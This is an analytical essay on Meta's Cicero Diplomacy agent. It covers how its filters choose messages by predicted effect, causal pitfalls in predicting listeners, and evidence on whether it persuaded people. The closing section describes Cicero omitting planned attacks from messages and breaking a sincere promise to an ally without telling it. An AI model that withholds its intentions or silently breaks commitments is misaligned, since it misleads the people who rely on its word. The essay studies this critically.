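Suppose Cicero, playing Austria, plans to attack Venice and drafts a message asking Italy whether Venice is well defended. People who ask such questions are often about to attack, so the message raises the probability of an attack in Austria's anchor policy. Say defending Venice is worth 0.15 to Italy whether or not Austria attacks, while leaving it undefended is worth 0.16 if Austria stays away and 0.11 if Austria attacks. With a 10 per cent chance of attack, leaving Venice undefended is worth 0.155, so Italy has no reason to defend it. With a 60 per cent chance, leaving it undefended is worth only 0.13, so defending is better. piKL therefore predicts that Italy is much more likely to defend after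 reading the question, and the draft gets a low score because Cicero's attack would probably fail.

The value filter alone would have no objection to a false reassurance. A draft in which Austria promises to stay away from Venice might score very well, since it makes Italy less likely to defend. But the promise also makes Cicero's planned attack look less likely, so the correspondence filter should discard it. Together, the filters favour messages that neither announce the attack nor deny it, such as a remark about Russia. (Whether it is honest to leave the attack out is a separate question.)

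The correspondence filter, as Bakhtin and colleagues describe it, would let through any denial of a planned move that the prediction model already gives a very low probability. If that probability is only 0.3 per cent, for example, no message can lower it by half a percentage point. The probability could easily be this low for a surprise attack. It could also be this low when Cicero has many units, because it is for the complete set of orders, and a large set can be unlikely even if each order is fairly ordinary.

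### How good are the scores?

To test the value filter, Bakhtin and colleagues gave Diplomacy experts pairs of messages from 127 situations. In each pair, one message had passed the filter and the other had been rejected. In 62 per cent of the cases where the experts had a preference, they chose the message that had passed. The difference from the 50 per cent expected by chance is statistically significant.

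The experts also judged only which message was better. Nobody sent both versions to comparable players to check whether the players responded as piKL predicted. So the test is better evidence that the filter removes bad messages than that piKL's predictions are accurate.

None of the published simulations removes only the value filter. In the closest test, Bakhtin and colleagues removed the intents and all the filters. This version scored 35.5 per cent against six imitation agents, while the full system scored 32.0 per cent. Each figure has an uncertainty of nearly 2 points, so the difference may be due to chance. When a version without intents or filters played against six copies of the full Cicero, it also did about as well as they did, scoring 14.5 per cent where equal players would average 14.3.

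The imitation agents were poor substitutes for human readers because their behaviour depended much more on how many messages they received than on what the messages contained. When Cicero sent about four times as many messages, its score against them rose from 32.0 to 50.4 per cent. A filter that improves wording could do little to raise Cicero's score against such opponents, so we can't tell from these unfavourable results how many points, if any, the value filter gained against people.

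Some outside evidence suggests that the value network, which supplies the numbers in step 4, is informative about human negotiation. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) applies it to the offers that players receive. The method translates an offer into a formal description of the moves involved, then uses Cicero's value estimates to check whether the offer is "too good to be true". A classifier that combined these estimates with the text of the messages detected human lies more accurately than Llama 3, a general language model from Meta, did after extra training for the task. This supports Cicero's estimates of what moves are worth, but it doesn't test whether Cicero can predict how a particular wording will change a player's orders.

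### What the score leaves out

Cicero scores a message only by its effect on the current turn. The value network's estimates depend on the board, not on what the players have said. Suppose two games reach the same position, but Italy trusts Austria in one and has just caught Austria in a lie in the other. Austria's prospects are surely worse in the second game, but the value network gives Austria the same number in both.

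Cicero can respond to the damage once it has happened. On the next turn, the anchor policy takes earlier messages and orders into account, so it may predict that Italy will be hostile. But a message's score does not include this future hostility. It also leaves out the benefit of a friendly message that changes nothing this year but might win an ally three years later.

*We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that Cicero's words and plans have to agree for so short a time that they can hardly be called consistent. The correspondence filter compares a draft message with Cicero's plan at that moment, and Cicero plans again after every message.

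The filters can also miss contradictions between Cicero's messages. In a test game, Cicero played Austria and asked Italy to move to Venice. Soon afterwards it wrote that it was not a fan of that move, and Italy replied, "You suggested I move to Venice!" The correspondence filter did not catch the contradiction because it compares a message with Cicero's own planned orders, not with its earlier requests. The developers relied on the nonsense classifiers to catch such mistakes, but the classifiers missed this one.

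The value filter can also score questions too low. Suppose Austria asks Italy what Russia has been saying. Italy's answer might reveal that Russia is about to attack, and Austria could then move an army to meet it. The question could be very valuable even if it doesn't change Italy's orders. But the filter measures only how a message changes the recipient's moves, so it would score this question about the same as small talk.

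Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero has little control over when to ask questions, explain its actions or reveal information for strategic reasons. An intent is a list of orders, and no order means "find out what Russia wants". Cicero does ask such questions, because its language model learned from people who asked them, but it doesn't estimate how useful the answer would be. The developers considered richer intents, which could have specified a tone or focused a message on a third player's moves. They decided against these because richer intents are harder to label in human messages, harder for the planning program to choose, and more likely to be unlike anything in the language model's training data.

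A separate model, rather than these scores, determines whether Cicero writes at all. That model learned from the timing of human messages and does not take Cicero's intents as input. Bakhtin and colleagues also added rules that make Cicero start a conversation in certain cases, such as when its plan has the two players supporting each other. The value filter then compares the drafts only with one another, not with sending nothing, so it keeps five of the eight drafts even if all of them would hurt Cicero's prospects.

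### Cicero does not learn from its messages' results

Cicero's language model was trained only to imitate human messages, and its self-play involved no conversation, so Cicero's training never used the results of its own messages. If a flattering phrase won Italy's support in one league game, Cicero was no more likely to use it in the next.

Cicero predicts the reaction to each message but doesn't use what actually happened to improve its later predictions or its style. This is nearly the opposite of a salesperson who never thinks about customers' reactions but gradually keeps the phrases that sell.

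Conversation was left out of self-play mainly because it would have taken too much computation, but Bakhtin and colleagues also point to earlier negotiation programs that learned by talking to each other. These programs did well at their tasks, but their language drifted until people could no longer understand it. Practising against agents that imitate people might have kept the language readable. But large numbers of friendly messages easily swayed those agents, so trial and error would probably have rewarded Cicero for flooding them with chatter.

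The lack of such training also limits Cicero's search for persuasive wording. The value filter can only choose among eight drafts from the language model, which writes what human players tend to write. A way of persuading people that no player tried in the 40,408 games is therefore unlikely to appear among the drafts, even if it would have scored highly.

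## How can a system tell words that change behaviour from words that only accompany it?

Cicero never learns from the results of its own messages, so its predictions about them are based on records of what people wrote and how they then moved. These records show which words go with which moves, but planning messages requires knowing which words cause a move. Allies, for example, often send each other friendly messages and support each other's attacks, so a model can learn that friendly messages predict support. But a player who starts to write friendlier messages won't necessarily get more support, because the alliance may cause both the friendly messages and the support.

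### A false thank-you

In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, England can convoy an army, which means using a fleet to carry it across the sea. Norway is the natural destination given England's opening, and the imitation model assigns it a probability of about 94 per cent. Russia would much prefer the army to land in Belgium, well away from the Russian centre of St Petersburg. Russia writes to England, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England has not agreed to this, but the model now assigns Belgium a probability of 85 per cent.

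As in Meta AI's example about Paris, the model seems to treat a sign of an agreement as a cause of the move. This explanation is the researchers' hypothesis, and one position isn't enough to establish how often the error occurs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 human games reach a position like this one. England agrees to go to Belgium in 3,000 of them, and Russia writes a thank-you in half of these, or 1,500. In the other 97,000 games, without an agreement, Russia sends a false thank-you in one game in 1,000, or 97. England goes to Belgium 90 per cent of the time after agreeing and 3 per cent of the time otherwise, whether or not Russia writes.

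England goes to Belgium in about 6 per cent of all these games, but in 85 per cent of the 1,597 games with a thank-you, because 94 per cent of those also had an agreement. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would predict Belgium after a thank-you, although the thank-you has no effect in this example. If Russia began to send a thank-you in every game, England would still go to Belgium only 6 per cent of the time.

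### Reading a message and choosing to send one

Statisticians write do(w) for the case where someone sends message w regardless of the circumstances that would normally prompt it. Let m be the recipient's move and θ the hidden circumstances, which here means whether there is an agreement. The two predictions are then

P(m | w) = Σ P(m | θ, w) · P(θ | w)

P(m | do(w)) = Σ P(m | θ, w) · P(θ)

where each sum runs over the possible values of θ. The first formula treats the message as evidence about θ, and the second does not. In the example, the first gives 85 per cent and the second gives 6. Message planning needs the second, but a model trained to predict what happens in recorded games supplies the first.

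*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a program can mislead itself in this way. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it, so a model trained on records of the expert's choices learns that the opened box contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random but treats its pick as if the expert had made it, it predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the correct probability is one half.

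Cicero's value filter can make this error because it adds Cicero's own draft to the conversation as if a person had written it. A person who thanks England for agreeing usually knows of an agreement. Cicero's language model can write the same sentence when there is none, and the filter would then count the draft as a sign that England will comply. The nonsense classifiers might catch a draft this blatant, but they are less likely to catch a remark that merely sounds like something an ally would write.

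The error can also build up over a conversation, since Cicero's earlier messages stay in the model's input. Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar build-up with five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the others. Their model imitated an expert who usually chose the best machine, but it was not told which machine that was. When the model treated its own past choices as the expert's, it settled mainly on a wrong machine in two of three runs. When it used only the payouts as evidence, and not its own choices, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

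More records of the same kind would not solve the problem, because however many there were, the messages would still come from people who had reasons to send them. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a program needs either assumptions about the hidden circumstances or an expert who can show it, during training, the right action in situations its own choices have created. For messages, the most direct evidence would come from sending messages chosen at random and recording what recipients did.

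The two predictions are close if the rest of the conversation already reveals the hidden circumstances. England's conversation with Russia contains no agreement, so a careful reader would give the thank-you little weight. The imitation model also had that conversation as input, but it had presumably seen too few false thank-yous to learn to check for an agreement.

### Allowing messages to matter only through predicted moves

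One could train a single network to rate drafts by predicting Cicero's final score directly from the board and the conversation, but that network could learn any correlation between words and results. For instance, players who are winning may write more confidently, so the network might rate a confident draft highly even if the draft changed nobody's orders.

Bakhtin and colleagues avoided this by letting a draft influence its score only by changing the anchor policy. They describe this as a causal structure in which "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs". In practice, the beliefs are Cicero's predictions of what players will do. If the confident draft leaves those predictions unchanged, it cannot raise the score.

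This still leaves the step from the draft to the anchor policy, which is where the false thank-you causes trouble. Here Cicero depends on piKL to discount moves that would hurt the recipient. Suppose a message asks for something that would cost the recipient 0.10 in expected value, and that the anchor policy gives a 90 per cent chance of compliance after the message. With λ at 0.03, piKL adjusts the odds as follows:

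(0.90 / 0.10) × exp(−0.10 / 0.03) = 9 × 0.036 ≈ 0.32

Odds of 0.32 to 1 are a probability of about 24 per cent. With λ at 0.3, the same calculation gives odds of 9 × 0.717 ≈ 6.4 to 1, or about 87 per cent, so piKL hardly changes the prediction. At that λ, the request would have to lower the recipient's expected score by about 0.66, more than four times an average player's score, before the predicted chance of compliance fell to one half.

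piKL can discount promises that are too good to be true in a similar way. The calculation includes a prediction of Cicero's own moves as well as the recipient's. If Cicero would lose a lot by keeping a promise, piKL lowers the probability that it keeps it, and the recipient in the calculation has less reason to act on the promise.

Cicero averages over six values of λ, so its overall prediction lies between these extremes. The table shows the result for the request that would hurt the recipient, assuming the anchor policy gave compliance a 5 per cent chance before the message and 90 per cent after it.

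| λ | Predicted compliance before the message | Predicted compliance after the message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 87% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 77% |
| 0.03 | 0.2% | 24% |
| 0.01 or lower (three values) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Average of all six | 1% | 31% |

The discount is large, from the anchor policy's 90 per cent down to 31. But the value filter compares drafts with one another, and this message still appears to raise the chance of compliance by 30 percentage points. If compliance is worth 0.05 to Cicero, the message gains about 0.015 over a draft that changes nothing, which is twice the difference that triggers the filter. So the filter could rank the message first even when complying would hurt the recipient and the message has no real effect.

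### What the discount misses

piKL tests whether a recipient would gain or lose by making a move. This is not the same as testing whether a message would lead the recipient to make it. The two tests come apart when a false correlation happens to fit the recipient's interests.

Suppose Italy would do equally well by supporting Austria or by holding. A chatty, friendly draft raises the anchor probability of support from 50 to 70 per cent, because such messages are common between allies in human games. Since the two moves are equally good for Italy, piKL leaves the prediction at 70 per cent for every value of λ. If friendliness is only a sign of an alliance, and Italy is not an ally, the true probability is still 50 per cent, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

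piKL can also be wrong in the opposite direction. People do sometimes agree to things that hurt them, because they trust the sender or misread the board. If a message really would persuade a player to make a bad move, piKL may mistake a true effect for a false correlation and discount it.

Bakhtin and colleagues write that Cicero's planning "eliminates" the weakness in the England example, but that the structure of the value filter only "partially mitigates" the problem of separating causes from correlations. The claims may differ partly because the example concerns Cicero's choice of its own orders, where λ is only 0.003. If Russia's message leaves the anchor policy at 85 per cent for Belgium and 15 per cent for Norway, Belgium gains an advantage of about 0.005. Cicero will still go to Norway if Norway's value exceeds Belgium's by more than that.

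"Eliminates" is a little too strong even for Cicero's own orders, because a false thank-you could still change a close decision. The thank-you would have more influence on the first turn, when Cicero multiplies λ by ten and the same change in the anchor policy would be worth about 0.05. The weaker claim is right for message planning, where Cicero predicts other players with values of λ up to 0.3.

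### Simulated players that respond to the number of messages

The same confusion between causes and correlations affected Meta's games between AI agents. In each game, one agent played against six copies of another. The imitation agents chose their moves directly from a model of human play, without piKL. Most matchups ran for 280 games, with the single agent playing each of the seven powers 40 times.

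| Single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Cicero agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero, sending no messages | 13.7% | not tested |
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero without nonsense filters | 35.8% | not tested |
| Cicero without intents or any filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Talkative Cicero | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Talkative Cicero without intents or filters | 52.0% | not tested |
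| Imitation agent, sending no messages | 1.1% | not tested |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Talkative imitation agent | 23.6% | 4.8% |

The talkative agents sent about four times as many messages as the ordinary ones. Cicero used the talkative setting in its league games against people. Against the imitation agents, Cicero's score fell by more than half when it sent no messages, and Bakhtin and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between an agent's score and the number of messages it sent.

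The content of Cicero's messages made no visible difference, even when Cicero was talkative. At the ordinary setting, removing the filters may have helped slightly, because more messages went out. The researchers think the imitation agents had learned to be friendly to anyone who wrote to them a lot, because people who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well.

Some of this is realistic, since a player who never writes will find few allies. But someone who looked only at these games might conclude that Cicero should write as much as possible and that its designers wasted their effort on planning what to write. In games with people, Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero was less persuasive than human players.

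The Cicero agents were much harder to sway. Extra talk raised a single Cicero's score against them from 14.3 to 15.7 per cent, with an uncertainty of 1.2 points, and barely helped the imitation agent. This suggests that planning protects a listener from being swayed by the amount of friendly talk. Cicero may still predict other listeners poorly, because it gives friendly talk much more weight when predicting their responses than when choosing its own orders, where λ is 0.003. Cicero agents may also be harder to sway than people, which would make them misleading test subjects too.

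### Testing message planners on simulated listeners

Developers often want to test a message planner on simulated listeners, because recruiting people is slow and expensive. Large language models are a natural way to simulate listeners, but they can make the same mistake as the imitation agents. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked about 1,000 people in the United States whether they would buy each of 40 grocery products at randomly chosen prices, and put similar questions to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. People bought less as the price rose, while the simulated customers' purchases first rose with the price and then fell.

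When the price was higher, the model filled in details that the question left open, giving higher prices for competing products and for the customer's last purchase. These prices go together in real shops, but the experiment was supposed to change only the one price. Describing the customers in more detail reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Every model tested gave better results when told how the experiment worked. The equivalent in Diplomacy would be to tell a simulated England that Russia would have sent its thanks in any case.

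Gui and Toubia also cite a comparison of GPT-4's predictions with the results of 70 studies of Americans. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 but were systematically too large. If this also held for small differences in wording, a planner that only ranks its drafts could still rank them fairly well, but its developers would overestimate how much the system influences people.

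A response model can also fail on messages from a new kind of sender. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2023), in *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, collected 87,000 decisions from 245 people who played a game against automated travel agents. In each round, the agent saw seven reviews of a hotel with their scores and sent the player the text of one. The player decided whether to go, and earned a point for choosing a good hotel or avoiding a bad one. One of the twelve agents always sent the best review, while another sent the best review if the hotel was good and the worst if it was bad.

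A glowing review is proof of a good hotel if it comes from the second of these travel agents, but only weak evidence if it comes from the first. Players found out after each round whether they had chosen well, so they could learn how far to trust their travel agent. A model trained on people's responses to one set of travel agents may therefore be wrong about their responses to another. Shapira and colleagues tested for this by training a model on responses to six of the travel agents and using it to predict how other people would respond to the remaining six. When the training data also included simulated players who learned over time, accuracy on the hardest 15 per cent of cases improved by 7.1 per cent.

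Cicero's response model learned from messages that people chose for their own reasons, but Cicero chooses its messages by a different rule. Each change to that rule could make the correlations the model learned between messages and responses less reliable. The same concern applies to the simulated users that some developers use when training assistants.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, 2026) builds a simulated listener more carefully by giving it an explicit set of beliefs that each message updates. This resembles Cicero's rule that messages matter only through beliefs. The listener scored 81 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for a human reference and 64 for ordinary language models in the same role. Even so, a listener can seem human over a whole conversation and still wrongly predict which of two wordings would influence a real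 person more.

The Diplomacy results suggest a simple check before trusting any simulated listener. Developers can keep the number of messages fixed and replace each one with a message from an unrelated conversation. If the planner does just as well, the listener is responding to how often it receives messages, and its reactions can't help the planner decide what to write.

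## Did Cicero's messages change what people did?

The best evidence comes from Cicero's games against people, because results from simulated listeners can be misleading. Between August and October 2022, Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league with five-minute turns. It sent 5,277 messages to 82 opponents, who did not know that one of the players was an AI. Bakhtin and colleagues report that its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

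Either average can be worked out from the other, because the scores in a game add up to 100 per cent. Cicero's lead of 11.5 points over the overall average of 14.3 is unlikely to be luck, because scores in Meta's simulated games suggest that an average over 40 games is uncertain by 4 or 5 points.

### Why winning is weak evidence

A high score could come from Cicero's moves alone. It could also come from reading other players' messages, since a player who tells Cicero about a planned attack helps it even if Cicero's replies have no effect. The no-press agent Diplodocus did about as well against people as Cicero did, in games where nobody could send messages. This doesn't prove that Cicero's messages were useless, because a silent player in Cicero's league would have been competing for allies against six people who could talk.

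According to Meta's *Cicero AI negotiates persuades and cooperates with people*, basing messages on plans helps Cicero coordinate with other players and persuade them. The league could not test this, because Cicero based its messages on plans in every game. Cicero's developers also never had people play against a version that sent no messages.

Bakhtin and colleagues give an example of Cicero changing someone's mind. Turkey demands Tunis from Cicero, which is playing France. Cicero refuses and suggests that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead. Turkey calls these impossible targets, so Cicero lists the fleet moves that would lead to Rome, and Turkey concedes the point. The planning program seems to have supplied the persuasive part, a route that the other player had missed. But that player was one of the researchers, in a test game, and a hand-picked example can't show how often this happens.

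### Cicero's orders before and after negotiation

To look for signs of coordination in the league games, Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero submitted each turn with those it would have chosen at the start of the turn, before anyone had sent a message. They also generated orders with Diplodocus, which ignores all messages. A support move counts as coordinated if the other player's unit makes the move the order supports. The count includes both support Cicero gave and support it received.

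| Orders | Supports given to other players | Supports that changed the outcome | Coordinated support moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero, start of turn | 5.775 | 1.100 | 2.075 |
| Cicero, after negotiation | 6.875 | 1.475 | 2.600 |
| Diplodocus | 7.375 | 0.975 | 1.575 |
| Human players | 6.921 | 1.721 | 3.514 |

The figures are averages per game. Negotiation raised the number of coordinated support moves by a quarter, or 21 more over the 40 games. The human players in the same games still coordinated considerably more. Diplodocus offered the most support but had the fewest coordinated moves, as one would expect from an agent that can't find out what its neighbours are planning.

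The comparison changes only Cicero's orders and keeps the orders the other players gave after negotiating, so the increase does not show that Cicero's messages affected what those players did. Suppose Cicero, playing Austria, first plans to hold in Serbia. Italy then writes that it is moving to Bulgaria and asks for help, and Cicero switches to supporting the move. This adds one coordinated support to the count, although Italy did what it had already planned to do.

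Now suppose that Cicero plans from the start to move from Vienna to Bohemia. Italy intends to hold, but Cicero asks for support, and Italy agrees and gives it. Cicero's message has changed Italy's orders, but Italy's support matches both the orders Cicero planned before the negotiation and those it submitted afterward, so it adds nothing to the increase in coordination. The comparison therefore mostly measures how well Cicero adapts to other people, and it can miss cases where they adapt to Cicero. The increase could still include some persuasion, for instance when Cicero changes its plan halfway through a turn and persuades an ally to follow.

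### Recording plans before the talking starts

In 24 games, Wongkamjan and colleagues compared the orders players planned before each round of talks with their final orders. For Cicero's plans, they used the intents it had computed. Each game had two to four human players, and Cicero agents filled the remaining seats. The researchers recruited the humans from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for about three hours. Turns lasted ten minutes. The human players knew they would face an AI and guessed which opponents were Cicero.

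Cicero agents won 20 of the 24 games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had had the same chance. Comparing players of the same country gives better evidence that Cicero was stronger. As Austria, Cicero agents finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people. The gap was much smaller for Italy, at 4.1 to 3.9.

The games produced 27,665 messages. To find the suggestions in them, the researchers used a parser, a program that turns a sentence into a formal description of who is to do what. They had trained and tested it on 8,878 passages of Diplomacy conversation annotated by hand, about half of which mentioned no move at all. For each order a that a sender suggests to player j, the measure of persuasion is

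Per = 1 if a ∈ Fⱼ and a ∉ Pⱼ, and otherwise Per = 0

where Pⱼ is the set of orders that player j planned before the negotiation and Fⱼ is the set that player j finally gave. If Italy had already planned the support that Austria asks for, the measure is zero, however much the message helps the two of them to coordinate.

People and Cicero both attempted persuasion in about 8 per cent of their messages. The table shows how often an attempt succeeded.

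| Sender | Recipient is a person | Recipient is Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

When Cicero suggested a move to a person, the suggestion succeeded about half as often as one from another person. Based on the number of messages, Cicero made an estimated 560 suggestions to people, of which about 60 succeeded, while people made around 180 to each other, of which about 40 succeeded. With this many suggestions, the difference is probably not due to chance, although suggestions within one game are not independent of each other.

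When experts checked a sample of about 4,800 messages, 81 per cent of the cases the detector had flagged as persuasion were real (its precision), and it had found 72 per cent of the real cases (its recall). If it made these errors equally often for all senders, the true success rates would all be about an eighth higher, and Cicero would still be half as persuasive as people.

The choice of measure may matter more than these errors. Cicero proposes moves it thinks the recipient is reasonably likely to make, so many of its suggestions may match what the recipient already had in mind. Such a suggestion can't count as a success, because the recipient's plan doesn't change. But it would seem to count as an attempt, since Wongkamjan and colleagues describe an attempt only as something the sender initiates. If so, part of Cicero's low success rate reflects good predictions rather than unpersuasive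 writing.

Players may also have switched to the suggested move for other reasons, and the study does not estimate how often this happened. The share of suggestions that caused a change could therefore be well below 10.9 per cent.

### What talking is worth among Cicero agents

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games with a Cicero agent in every seat. In each game, three agents chosen at random could send messages and the other four could not. The three had one of these kinds of communication, for 60 games each:

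- ordinary messages in English;
- only those messages that the parser recognised as being about game actions;
- random messages from old human games, matched to the sender's country, the recipient's country and the year.

A regression then estimated how many supply centres an agent gained from its kind of communication and from the country it played. Agents using the best kind, messages about game actions only, gained 0.2 more centres than those sending random messages (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 0.9). Agents playing France gained 2.8 more than those playing Russia (95 per cent interval 2.0 to 3.6).

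In *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, an article from one of the institutes involved, Lee reports co-author Jonathan May's view that Cicero plays well because it knows which moves to make, and that it "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". The league data are evidence against the second claim, since Cicero's orders fitted other players' moves better after negotiation than before.

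The self-play result is also weaker than it looks. The gain of 0.2 centres is over agents that sent random messages, so it doesn't measure the benefit of talking over staying silent. The upper end of the interval, 0.9 centres, would be a substantial advantage, since seven players share 34 centres, an average of just under five each. Each talking agent also had only two others that could answer it. If the three were England, Turkey and Italy, for example, England would have had little to arrange with either partner early in the game.

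In one of Meta's own simulations, by contrast, Brown and colleagues put a version of Cicero that neither wrote nor read messages against six ordinary Cicero agents. It scored 10.5 per cent, with an uncertainty of 1 point, where an equal player would have scored 14.3. Being left out of the conversation therefore seems to lower a player's score by about a quarter, even among agents that messages hardly affect. The simulation doesn't separate the effect of not writing messages from that of not reading them.

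Being able to negotiate does not help every agent. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a set of planning and social reasoning tests for language models, OpenAI's o1 finished Diplomacy games with fewer supply centres when negotiation was allowed.

### Coordination, distrust and slow influence

Cicero's messages may have mainly helped players coordinate their moves, and seldom persuaded anyone to make a move they had not considered. Support in Diplomacy fails unless two orders match exactly, so a message can be valuable just by telling an ally which province to name. The league data fit this interpretation, and so do studies of human play. When Li and colleagues trained models to predict players' gains from their negotiation tactics, talk about moves was the most informative input, well ahead of building rapport. However, the models were right only about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent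 for guessing.

Coordination still changes what people do when, for example, an ally who was undecided between two supports picks the one Cicero asks for. But coordination relies much less on a response model than persuasion does, because Cicero only has to state its plan clearly to someone who already wants to cooperate. It doesn't need to predict which of eight wordings will work best.

People may also have been reluctant to follow suggestions from an AI. They could usually tell which players were Cicero. Their guesses had an average F-score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, of 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end. In 52 per cent of survey responses after the games, players disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31 per cent for plans with other players. Brown and colleagues mention that several players in an earlier no-press experiment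 said they had tried to identify the agent so that they could attack it.

The success rates give this explanation some support. Cicero agents aren't biased against AI senders, and when they were the recipients, people succeeded only slightly more often than Cicero did (8.6 versus 7.0 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was large only when the recipient was a person. Besides distrust, this pattern could also arise because human recipients respond to warmth, humour or a well-timed appeal to an old favour, which people write better than Cicero does and which have little effect on a Cicero agent.

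If distrust explains most of the gap, Cicero may have been more persuasive in the league, where no player seems to have realised that it was an AI. No one recorded the league players' plans, so we can't check. A better test would randomly label each sender as Cicero or a person, regardless of which it really was.

The measurements also miss influence that builds up slowly. The detector looks back only one message and detects suggested moves but not proposals of friendship. If Turkey persuades Italy to become an ally in the first year, and Italy leaves Turkey's border alone for the next five years, the detector records nothing. Li and colleagues found that eventual winners of human games used more negotiation tactics than losers did, even among players with the same number of centres. One would expect this if building relationships patiently helps players win, although winners may simply be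 more active in every respect.

A better measure of slow influence would probably show a wider gap between people and Cicero, because Cicero plans its messages only for the current turn. Longer turns might also widen the gap. MetaAI_Official explained that the team first aimed for games with 24 hours per turn, but switched to five minutes because a single slow game can take months. In the slower games, people write longer messages and have time to question an agent's mistakes. *On the Diplomacy AI*, a commentary written after Cicero's release, argues that short turns favour the AI because time pressure hardly affects it, and predicts that it would do worse against people with more time to negotiate.

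### How to test the value filter on people

None of these results isolates the effect of the value filter, the part of Cicero that chooses messages by predicting their effects. No published study has removed or altered the filter in games with people. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned 5 to 10 further human games in which Cicero could send only information about moves, but those games would test the effect of ordinary English rather than the filter. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) varied whether people received move and message advice from Cicero in a dozen games, but did not change the filter.

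A suitable experiment would keep Cicero's planning, intents and other filters the same. Whenever the value filter acted, the program would randomly send, with equal probability, either one of the five drafts that the filter kept or one of the three that it discarded. As in the earlier study, recipients would enter their plans before the negotiation. Because the choice is random, an existing alliance or agreement could not explain a difference in how recipients responded.

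Such an experiment is feasible but would have to be fairly large. If recipients made the intended move after 30 per cent of the kept drafts and 25 per cent of the discarded ones, the researchers would need about 1,250 messages of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The filter acts about 15 per cent of the time, so Cicero would have to send people nearly 17,000 messages. At the message rate in the 24 games with several Cicero agents, that would take nearly 60 games, and somewhat more in practice because messages in the same conversation are not independent.

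Switching the filter off would be a much less efficient test. Cicero would then choose at random from all eight drafts, and five times out of eight it would pick one that the filter would have kept. The difference between the two versions would shrink from 5 percentage points to less than 2, so the experiment would need about seven times as many games. Comparing final scores would be even less efficient, because a single game's score varies so much that detecting a gain of 3 points would take about 1,400 games with each version.

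Researchers could learn more from each game by measuring the recipient's whole set of orders instead of a single move. Cicero's value network, which *Should I Trust You?* applies to players' offers, could estimate how good the recipient's actual orders were for Cicero. Researchers could then compare that estimate with the score the filter predicted for the draft. This would show whether the predictions are accurate as well as whether the filter helps.

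An easier first step would be to replay one turn many times and change only the draft message. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a tool that replays a phase of the game this way. Its developers used it to test how changes to a language model's prompt affected the model's orders. The recipients in such a test would be language models, so the test could help researchers choose promising situations for the games with humans but could not replace those games.

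Even the full experiment would measure only effects on the same turn. A discarded draft that reveals an attack might have lost Cicero a province that year if sent, while a kept draft that hides the attack might lose it an ally for the rest of the game. To detect the loss of an ally, the researchers would have to apply the same rule to a recipient throughout a game and count how often that player still supported Cicero several turns later.

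## Does choosing words for their effects lead to deception?

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The claim rests on the fact that Cicero's language model receives the orders Cicero plans to submit, so what it writes about them will normally be true when Cicero sends the message. A program built to lie could give its language model different orders from the ones it submits. Bakhtin and colleagues did not publish a count of the promises Cicero kept and broke.

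This design rules out deliberate decoy plans, but other players can still form false beliefs. One reason is that the value filter tends to discard drafts containing information that would hurt Cicero, such as a planned attack. Brown and colleagues describe this as exercising discretion about what the agent reveals. A player Cicero is about to attack may receive a friendly message about another player's fleet.

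The language model also makes mistakes, and the correspondence filter misses some messages that contradict Cicero's plan. The model invents details about a personal life because people in the training games chatted about theirs. The developers blocked roughly 100 words and phrases to reduce this, but no list can cover everything a person might mention.

Cicero can also make a promise it plans to keep and then change its plan.

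### A sincere promise that Cicero breaks

Suppose that Cicero plays Austria and has an army in Serbia. Italy asks for support for a move from Greece to Bulgaria. With two minutes left in the turn, supporting Italy is worth 0.18 to Cicero, and moving the army to Rumania instead is worth 0.17. (These numbers are invented.) Cicero plans to support Italy and tells Italy so. The message matches the plan, so it passes the correspondence filter.

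A minute later, Russia offers to support Austria into Rumania. Cicero plans again, and the move to Rumania is now worth 0.20. The promise to Italy still affects the choice, because the anchor policy gives the support it promised Italy a probability of 50 per cent and the move to Rumania only 10 per cent. With λ at 0.003, this adds 0.003 × log(0.50 / 0.10), or about 0.005, in favour of keeping the promise. Cicero changes its orders because breaking the promise gains it more than that, 0.02.

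Nothing in the program requires Cicero to tell Italy that its plan has changed. The model that determines whether Cicero writes does not take Cicero's plan as input, so a new plan does not prompt a new message. If Cicero does write to Italy again, the correspondence filter should stop it from repeating the promise, which now contradicts the plan. But the value filter might discard a draft that mentions the change, for instance if Cicero benefits from an Italian attack that keeps a Turkish army busy, so Italy may hear nothing more about Bulgaria until its attack fails.

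A promise can already be out of date when Cicero sends it. For example, the machine that handles the conversation with Italy does not restart when Russia sends a message. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this makes messages "slightly stale".

### The charge of premeditated deception

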